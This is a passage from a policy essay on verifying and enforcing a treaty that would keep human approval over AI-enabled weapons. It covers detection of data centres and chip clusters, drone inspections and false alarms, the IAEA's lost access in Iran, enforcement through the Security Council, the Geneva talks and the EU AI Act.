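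Satellites can also find much smaller sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) draws about 10 MW. It could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers would be unusual for a building that size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. They also cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

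Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, like data centres, use a lot of power around the clock. But inspectors who can enter a building can quickly tell from the inside whether it is a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned it into a data centre.

A state that works hard at concealment has a better chance of avoiding detection. It could build underground or inside a working factory, and generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but do not rule it out. The state could also hide chips at a declared site. Baker's examples include using secret rooms or areas that supposedly contain no chips, and moving chips around during an inspection.

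Purchase records cover some of what satellites miss. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster would then have at most about a million chips, which is still a very high limit. Some of the missing chips were probably smuggled, since Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China by 2025.

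Tracing a chip to a company does not always show which building the chip is in. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The project concentrates on the largest sites, so the rest is not necessarily hidden. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because several modest sites could share one training run.

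Inspectors who found a hidden site would still have to check it for human approval, as they would a declared one.

### A small cluster of chips

A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and draws about 100 kilowatts, no more than millions of ordinary businesses in the United States each use. Satellites and electricity bills are almost useless for finding data centres this small. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise might confirm a suspicion, but someone has to place them near the right building first. If the owner keeps the cluster off the internet, there is no outside traffic to intercept.

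A cluster this small can run some of the best models available. The leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, which leaves some 280 gigabytes for the model's working data. Even at 200 tokens a second per chip, a tenth of the speed that Cankaya and colleagues assumed for a large data centre, the cluster could produce more strike orders than any army needs, at about 460,000 answers of 600 tokens a day.

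Supply records and informants are the best remaining sources. Scher and colleagues rate both supply-chain tracking and whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification of clusters of any size. They propose registering chips in stages after a treaty takes effect: clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters within two years.

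The timetable looks optimistic if a government is hiding chips from its treaty partners at a small site, which employs few people and leaves few documents. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 95% if 300 people know and about 5% if five people know.

### One drone or one computer

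Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In October, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that drone deliveries to the army's procurement agency had risen to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and output has probably grown a good deal since.

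The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025. Ukraine, at 10 million drones a year, makes that many drones in under three hours. Most of them need a pilot, and a satellite image of the factory would not show which ones could operate without one. A laptop running a small open-weight model is even harder to spot, because it looks the same whether it is translating a letter or running an agent that breaks into computer networks without human supervision.

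| Source | Large data centre | Small cluster of chips | One drone or computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Show construction, cooling and power lines, but can miss underground or disguised sites | Show an ordinary building | Show nothing useful |
| Supply records | Trace most bulk purchases, but miss smuggled chips | List the original buyers, but miss resales | Miss parts that anyone can buy |
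| Intelligence | Can pick up contracts, orders and messages, but other states may not believe it | Needs a lead to know where to look | Can reveal an army's general practice, but rarely a single device |
| Whistleblowers | Many people could talk, unless they are loyal or afraid | Only a handful of people know | Soldiers may report what their unit does, but perhaps nobody knows about one altered drone |

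Searchers therefore do best against the sites that an army evading an approval rule has least need to build.

### Why treaties set thresholds

A threshold spares inspectors from looking for everything. Negotiators try to set it low enough that anything below it is fairly harmless, and high enough that inspectors can find most of what is above it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for instance, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

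The limit of sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, discussed earlier, comes from the 2025 treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The limit covers memory as well as computing power, to make it harder to spread a prohibited training run over many small clusters. They chose sixteen partly because smaller clusters become increasingly infeasible to find, and they expect even this limit to be hard to enforce.

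Almost all the systems that matter for human oversight fall below the declaration threshold. They include every drone, every laptop, and a sixteen-chip cluster running a leading open-weight model. The draft excludes them deliberately, acknowledging that nobody can stop people from running models whose weights are already public. But an army could draft all its strike orders on a cluster it never had to declare.

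Lowering the limit would not help for long. Twelve H100s have 960 gigabytes of memory, which is just too little for a one-terabyte model, but the model would fit if someone compressed it slightly. Barnett warns that containing a dangerous model would require monitoring every cluster able to run it, including small ones, and that this may be prohibitively difficult.

### Most alarms would be false

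Suppose an army has 100,000 drones, and 100 of them break the rules because they can fire without approval. Inspectors have a quick scan that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Comply | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. The scan is fairly accurate, but the compliant drones outnumber the others by 999 to one, so a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than the violations produce real ones.

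The total number of alarms could reveal illegal drones only if inspectors knew the scan's error rate very precisely. At a rate of 1%, an army with no illegal drones would set off about 1,000 alarms, so 1,094 would be suspiciously many. But if the true rate were 1.1%, the same army would set off about 1,100.

Scanning the flagged drones again with a different test would help a great deal. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 90 illegal drones and 10 legal ones would fail both. But the mistakes may well coincide, because an unusual radio that causes an error in one test could cause the same error in the other. Inspectors would then have to open up the remaining drones and face the difficulties over secret software described earlier.

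False alarms are much less of a problem for data centres, because there are few large sites and inspectors can settle each case with a visit. Alarms from the drone scan would also be more reliable if cheating were widespread. If 10,000 of the 100,000 drones broke the rule, the scan would produce 9,500 true alarms and 900 false ones, so about 91% of the alarms would be real. An inspectorate could reasonably use such a scan to find out whether an army had converted a large part of its fleet, but it should not accuse anyone because of a single alarm.

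### Substitutes for searching

If inspectors cannot find finished systems, governments can try to control the parts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a chain of custody for advanced chips, under which the last recorded holder is responsible for any that go missing. This would give companies a reason to watch their customers, and auditors would check the register of holders at random.

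This works better for large diversions than for small ones. If auditors checked 10,000 chips out of a million, they would almost certainly find at least one of 1,000 missing chips, but would have only about a 15% chance of finding one of sixteen. Barnett therefore also recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres. Neither measure would do much to control a $70 guidance module. Nvidia computers have already been found in Russian drones despite Western export controls.

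Governments could also hold manufacturers liable for drones that users can easily convert to fire without approval. Commercial suppliers would probably respond by fitting better locks. Liability would probably have less effect on military suppliers, because their customer is usually the state, which is unlikely to punish a company for delivering what it ordered. Ukraine's procurement agency, for example, orders drones by the million. Liability could also make developers more careful about releasing model weights, but it wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

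Export licences are more effective when they come with a reward. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally get approval to buy AI chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. A country that wanted chips would therefore have a reason to join and accept monitoring. The amount of smuggling that Scher and colleagues estimate shows how easily chips can get past such controls. Export controls are also little use against a country that already makes its own drones and can buy the electronics anywhere.

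Negotiators could instead confine the treaty to large systems. Baker and colleagues limit their study of verification in a similar way, covering only AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. For weapons, a treaty might cover large missile-carrying drones and leave out small ones that crash into their targets. Inspectors could then do most of what the treaty required, and nobody would mistake their reports for a guarantee about the smaller systems.

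Armies might put their effort into whatever the treaty leaves out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the major powers scrap dozens of their largest warships. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and navies soon began competing to build cruisers of the maximum size. Armies are already shifting to small drones, so a treaty on large systems might cover a shrinking share of the killing.

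The last substitute is a norm that outsiders enforce by exposing violations. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has no standing inspectorate, but campaigners publish a yearly report, *Landmine Monitor*, naming governments and armed groups that still use mines. Journalists and investigators could do the same for autonomous weapons by collecting wreckage, videos and soldiers' accounts. A treaty would make their work more effective because they could show that a government had broken a commitment. The Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia embarrassed Russia, but Russia had never promised to keep a person in control of it.

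Norms of this kind are weakest when governments feel threatened. In 2025 five countries bordering Russia openly decided to leave the mine treaty. An army that wanted autonomous drones could formally keep its promise while secretly breaking it, since drones are much easier to alter undetected than minefields are to lay undetected.

### Whether small violations matter

Nitze's test allows inspectors to miss a few illegal drones. A violation big enough to matter should involve factories, training courses and thousands of soldiers, some of whom may talk. This is a good argument for a treaty on large data centres. It also holds for a few altered drones, so an inspectorate should look for signs of mass conversion rather than spend its budget on isolated cases.

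But cheap systems can be made in large numbers. If just 1% of the drones Ukraine's factories now make were autonomous, that would be 100,000 a year. Software also lets a small violation become a large one quickly. A state that hides 100 centrifuges has to build thousands more before it has a serious enrichment plant, and inspectors may notice, whereas a state that has tested autonomous software on 100 drones can copy it to 100,000 others of the same type, perhaps in a few days. The 100 test drones are therefore worth finding, even though they have little military significance and false alarms would far outnumber them in a scan.

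Militias and terrorist groups are a separate problem because they do not sign treaties. A treaty could oblige states to control them, as UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has done since 2004 for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Such an obligation might help against workshops and arms dealers, but it is unlikely to do much against a group that downloads a model and buys its parts online.

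Two rival armies could still benefit from restraining each other, since a militia with a few hundred drones is not what either fears most. The arrangement would be in more danger if one army supplied autonomous drones to a militia it sponsored and denied it. That army's arsenal would pass inspection, and its rival would have to prove where the militia's drones came from by tracing parts that are sold almost everywhere.

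## Getting inspectors in and acting on what they find

Re-running records, testing operators and opening up a drone all depend on a government letting inspectors in. A treaty can specify who may inspect, how quickly, and what happens if the host refuses, but it cannot guarantee access. Iran has a binding safeguards agreement but has kept the IAEA out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025.

### Consent at the signing and at the gate

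States have often limited weapons without letting anyone check. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. They also found that the number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s. New START, a 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 and has no successor.

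Wan and colleagues conclude that the most durable inspection systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Human oversight of drones meets the second condition fairly well, because spy satellites cannot show whether a person approved a strike. The first condition is doubtful, because a general may worry more about losing while his own drones wait for permission than about the enemy's drones firing without it.

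A government consents to inspection when it joins a treaty, and in practice must consent again each time inspectors ask to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to make the second consent nearly automatic. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that any member can demand a challenge inspection and that inspectors can come on 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council, or 31 members, vote to stop it. In the UN Security Council, a single permanent member could block it with a veto.

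The convention then gives the host some protection. The host may keep the team out of the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, and it may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before they enter. A delay of that length leaves little time to clean up a nerve-agent plant, but an army could reload a drone's software many times over. An AI inspector may also need to examine the computers that the host has logged off.

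An AI treaty would need a different bargain. For instance, the inspectorate might install devices that send it hashes of all the software at the site within minutes of a request. The host could then take longer to admit inspectors, because they could detect any later change to the software by comparing hashes.

### Choosing the inspectors

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) analyses 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for treaties between two states. This is partly because the number of pairs of states that might want to inspect each other grows quickly with membership. The Convention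 on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, has 128 members and therefore 8,128 such pairs.

If the United States and China made a treaty, they would probably do the inspecting themselves. For 13 years under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Rivals have strong reasons to inspect thoroughly, and each knows that it will lose its own access if it shuts the other out. But they also have reasons to spy and to exaggerate, and other countries may not believe their reports.

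Such an arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it. The United States and Russia paused their New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like an AI treaty to copy another feature of bilateral treaties. In their data, ten clauses forbid states to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance, and seven forbid concealment. All 17 are in bilateral treaties. START I even stopped both sides from encrypting most of the data their missiles broadcast during test flights. But no army would agree to leave its drone commands unencrypted in a war, so these clauses would do much less to protect checks on human oversight.

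For a treaty with many members, they recommend creating a new agency instead of giving the IAEA extra duties. It would deal with industry much as the OPCW does, but would rely mainly on remote monitoring, which institutional inspectors use eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. A global network would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when something looked wrong or a member asked.

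Hiring staff would be difficult. By the salary figures mentioned earlier, senior AI engineers earn from about 4 to nearly 40 times as much as arms inspectors. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years, and already loses expertise as a result. But higher salaries would cost little by military standards. The OPCW has roughly 100 inspectors, and paying that many people $500,000 each, the low end for senior AI engineers, would cost $50 million a year, less than one modern fighter jet. A human-oversight inspectorate would also need interviewers and former drone operators, who cost less than AI engineers.

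An alternative is to certify national regulators and let them inspect. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this for civilian AI in 2023. Under their proposal, countries whose regulators failed certification would lose trade in AI products and in the chips needed to make them. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The UN's aviation agency audits national authorities, and the United States stops foreign airlines from adding flights if their home authority falls short of international standards.

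Certification would expose far fewer secrets, since foreigners would examine the regulator's work rather than the models, and the penalty would not require a Security Council vote. But the aviation convention excludes military aircraft, and an AI version would probably exclude military AI. Even if it covered military AI, the regulator and the army would answer to the same government. A certificate would show that the state had a procedure for checking its drones, but it would provide very little evidence that the drones waited for human approval.

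Certification therefore suits companies, and mutual inspection seems a more plausible way to start with armed drones. A new agency makes most sense for large data centres, where many countries have an interest in the result and inspectors can do much of the work remotely.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose triggering an inspection automatically when the monitoring network detects an anomaly in someone's use of computing power, so that no state has to accuse another. They argue that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, which supports their argument.

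A human-oversight rule might trigger an inspection when a unit has used more missiles than it has recorded approvals, or when a control station's sealed records stop arriving. Computing power is the wrong trigger because it doesn't show whether anyone gave approval. In a war, both missing approvals and missing records would occur constantly for innocent reasons. An army that had to admit inspectors after every jammed radio link would soon leave the treaty, so negotiators would have to set the threshold high enough to ignore isolated gaps.

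A trigger also settles only who makes the accusation. Many governments have been willing to accuse Iran, but inspectors still can't get in.

### What the IAEA lost sight of in Iran

*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), which Director General Rafael Grossi sent to the agency's board in June, records how access broke down. The table also includes later events.

| Date | Event | Effect on inspections |
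|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The board finds that Iran has not complied with its safeguards agreement, and Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan | Inspectors plan to visit the plant the next day |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel starts bombing Iran, and the United States joins in on 22 June | The agency stops work and later withdraws its inspectors for their safety |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation | The bombed sites stay closed |
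| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on procedures for all declared sites | Inspectors have a plan for returning |
| 20 November 2025 | The board passes a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement | The plan lapses |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | The agency stops work again |
| June 2026 | Washington and Tehran sign a memorandum to end the war | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant only |
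| 9 September 2026 | The board reports Iran to the UN Security Council | The bombed sites stay closed |

When the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. Other governments worried most about the 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this material, which contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about 10.6 times the 25 kg that the agency calls a significant quantity. A year later, the IAEA could not state the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. The agency has traditionally aimed to check such material every month, so by November 2026 it had missed about 17 checks.

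Commercial satellite pictures showed the agency damage to buildings at the Natanz enrichment site and to a heavy-water plant. They also showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to go and look, and Iran refused.

Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the war, and the declaration is of little use to them if they cannot find the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November in which the IAEA admits that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

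Bomb damage does not explain all the refusals. The attacks of June 2025 left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities intact, but in the spring of 2026 inspectors entered none of these outside Bushehr. The agency had also lost some access before the war. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have had no access to the workshops where it makes centrifuges since then.

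Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In August, Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported a demand for special rules on inspecting sites in wartime. By late November the demand had grown. The head of Iran's nuclear organization ruled out inspections under threat while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). (Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster.)

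The complaint has some merit, because the United States sits on the board that demands access and also bombed some of the sites. Grossi has said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he also insists that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that four Western governments, quoting Grossi, told the board in November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. The only inspections in the previous quarter had again been at Bushehr.

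An AI inspectorate would find it harder to recover from such an absence. If Iran opened the tunnels tomorrow, inspectors could weigh the uranium and learn fairly quickly whether 440 kg was still there. A drone unit has no comparable stock to weigh, so if it shut inspectors out for 17 months, nobody could reconstruct who had approved its attacks unless sealed records had kept accumulating. Inspectors would probably also leave when the bombing started, as the IAEA's did, which is when an army is most tempted to drop the approval step.

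### A memorandum without a date

The memorandum of June 2026 shows what can go wrong when negotiators agree on inspection only in principle. Under its eighth paragraph, which Axios' *READ* (2026) reproduces, the two governments would decide what to do with Iran's enriched uranium through a mechanism still to be agreed. At a minimum, Iran would dilute the uranium on site under IAEA supervision.

Grossi took this to mean that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. "This is going to happen," he said on 24 June. The day before, Iran's foreign ministry had said that no inspections of the bombed sites were scheduled, as ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reports. Both could rely on the paragraph, because it required supervision, which is impossible without access, but left the mechanism for a later agreement.

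The two governments had given themselves 60 days to work out the rest. Fighting soon undercut their promises, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* suggests. In early September, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

If negotiators wrote only that an international body "shall supervise" human control of drones, they would leave the same gap. They would have to specify which bases inspectors may visit, how much notice is required, what equipment inspectors may bring, and what happens to inspections if fighting breaks out.

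### From a finding to a penalty

IAEA inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the board, and the board's 35 member governments vote on whether a state is in non-compliance. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but took another 15 months to report this to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) described the referral as required by the agency's statute. Nitze's test requires detection in time to respond, and in this case the response took longer than the detection.

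An AI treaty should copy a distinction in the board's resolution of June 2025. The board found that Iran's lack of cooperation over undeclared material was itself non-compliance. Separately, it found that the agency could not verify that nobody had diverted nuclear material. Neither was a finding that Iran was building a bomb. Inspectors of human oversight will seldom be able to prove that an operator approved strikes without thinking, but they can often prove that an army withheld the records. A treaty that made only unthinking approval a violation would produce very few findings.

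Wasil points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. It can refer a case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes new sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China voted against the referral.

The previous referral, in 2006, achieved much more because the great powers were willing to act together on the inspectors' findings. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't. The sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018. UN sanctions returned in 2025, although Russia and China do not accept them as valid.

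Findings can also make things worse. After the board criticized Iran in November 2024, Tehran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60% enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Israel attacked in June 2025, one day after the board's finding. Alvira (2026) writes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the finding "seemed to mark the beginning of a serious escalation". The timing alone does not prove that the finding caused the attack, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors of its AI systems will have noticed the sequence.

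Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, likes the idea of such an agency but points out that war happened in Iran even though hardly anyone doubted the inspectors' main conclusions. He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can follow large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a weapon, and they could follow the ten largest data centres more easily than a company's decision to switch off a safety feature. A decision to remove the approval step from a drone would be similarly hard to follow.

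There is also less time to react. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb so that diplomats would have time to respond. Brundage stresses that nobody knows how quickly dangerous changes to AI systems could happen, but he thinks some could take hours, minutes or even seconds, which is too little time for any board to meet.

Even without enforcement, other governments can use a finding to judge whether their own restraint is safe. They can impose sanctions, stop selling chips, or suspend their own obligations. Suspension is the traditional remedy in arms control, but it suits this treaty badly. If one army lets its drones fire without human approval and its rival responds by doing the same, more people are exposed to the weapons the treaty was meant to control. Trade penalties would be a better first response, at least against countries that need the imports.

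### When the violator has a protector

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but investigators later concluded that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons. Some of those findings came from a joint team of the UN and the OPCW. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council in 2017. The OPCW's members got around the veto in 2018, when they voted by a large majority to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for attacks. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights in the organization. Stronger penalties still needed the Security Council's approval, and Wasil notes that Russia blocked them there.

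After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let OPCW inspectors back in, and the inspectors already had years of evidence about gaps in the old declarations. A finding that nobody can enforce may still become useful when the government changes, though it did not help the Syrians who died in the meantime.

Russia can protect itself with its own veto in the UN Security Council. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russia's army had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian soldiers, and imposed sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but Wasil found no official OPCW investigation of the allegation as of November 2024.

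The United States would be just as hard to hold to account. On 28 February 2026, an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation, which concluded that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had probably relied on old data that still listed the school as a military compound. They add that the people involved effectively deferred to the software. An AI inspectorate could ask the Pentagon for logs of what those people saw on their screens and how long they looked, but if the Pentagon refused, the United States could veto any response by the Security Council.

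Negotiators can make the Council less important by writing penalties into the treaty. A majority of members could suspend a violator's vote, as the OPCW's members did, or a finding of violation could automatically end the country's right to buy AI chips from other members. Losing that right would be an effective penalty for most countries, which import all their advanced chips, but it would be weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

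### What the Geneva conference decided

At the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026, members, who decide by consensus, failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Instead, Jurist reports, they gave the group of experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide whether it is binding only after the drafting is finished.

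The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts can now draft provisions, but any one state can still insist at the end that they are voluntary.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries as supporters of a binding instrument, though Jurist describes some of them as merely open to negotiations.

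China's position is harder to classify. In working papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, it supported prohibiting fully autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. To meet that definition, a weapon must, among other things, operate without human control throughout its task and be impossible to stop once it has started. The ban would not cover a drone with a stop button, even if nobody ever pressed it. Inspectors could check such a rule quite easily, but it would prohibit almost none of the weapons that armies want.

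The elements that the experts adopted in September do not appear to provide for inspectors. They rely on each state's own measures, and Türkiye and Russia have both made clear that they want to keep it that way. The detailed verification schemes, such as Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records, come from researchers outside the talks. States could add a modest version in the next two years, such as a duty to keep records of attacks for a fixed period. Even if states will not accept an inspectorate now, those records would give a later one something to examine.

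States that want more could negotiate outside the consensus forum. Wan and colleagues recommend following the example of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, whose supporters agreed on the goal before negotiations began, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. By their count, 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might strengthen the norm against them, but its inspectors would mostly visit countries that were not suspected of violations.

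Direct talks between Washington and Beijing could therefore matter more for inspection than a treaty they both refuse to join. Their officials held a first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no joint commitments. The two presidents issued their statement on nuclear weapons that November. Neither the meeting nor the statement involved inspection.

### Europe's access to AI companies

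The European Union comes closest to compulsory inspection of advanced AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from the developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

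The act also has a weak form of automatic trigger. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a serious risk, and the Commission can then open an evaluation without a complaint from any member government.

American companies must accept this access to sell in Europe, so the law shows that a public authority can demand to see a foreign developer's most valuable secrets without a treaty. It is weaker evidence of what armies would accept, because the act excludes military uses and a state can keep inspectors out by force, while a company that rejects the terms has to leave the European market. The act's rules on general-purpose models also provide for access to documents and software, but not for surprise visits to data centres.

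The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers already disagree about where the line falls. On a broad reading of the exemption, the Commission has no say over how a company tests a model before releasing it. On a narrow reading, an experiment that affects people or computers outside the company is not exempt, whatever the company intended.

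Drafters of a human-oversight treaty would face the same problem with much more at stake. Armies routinely test new drones in combat, and an army that wanted to avoid inspection could call a whole squadron experimental. The exemption for experimental systems would have to end no later than when a weapon was loaded with live ammunition and sent towards people.
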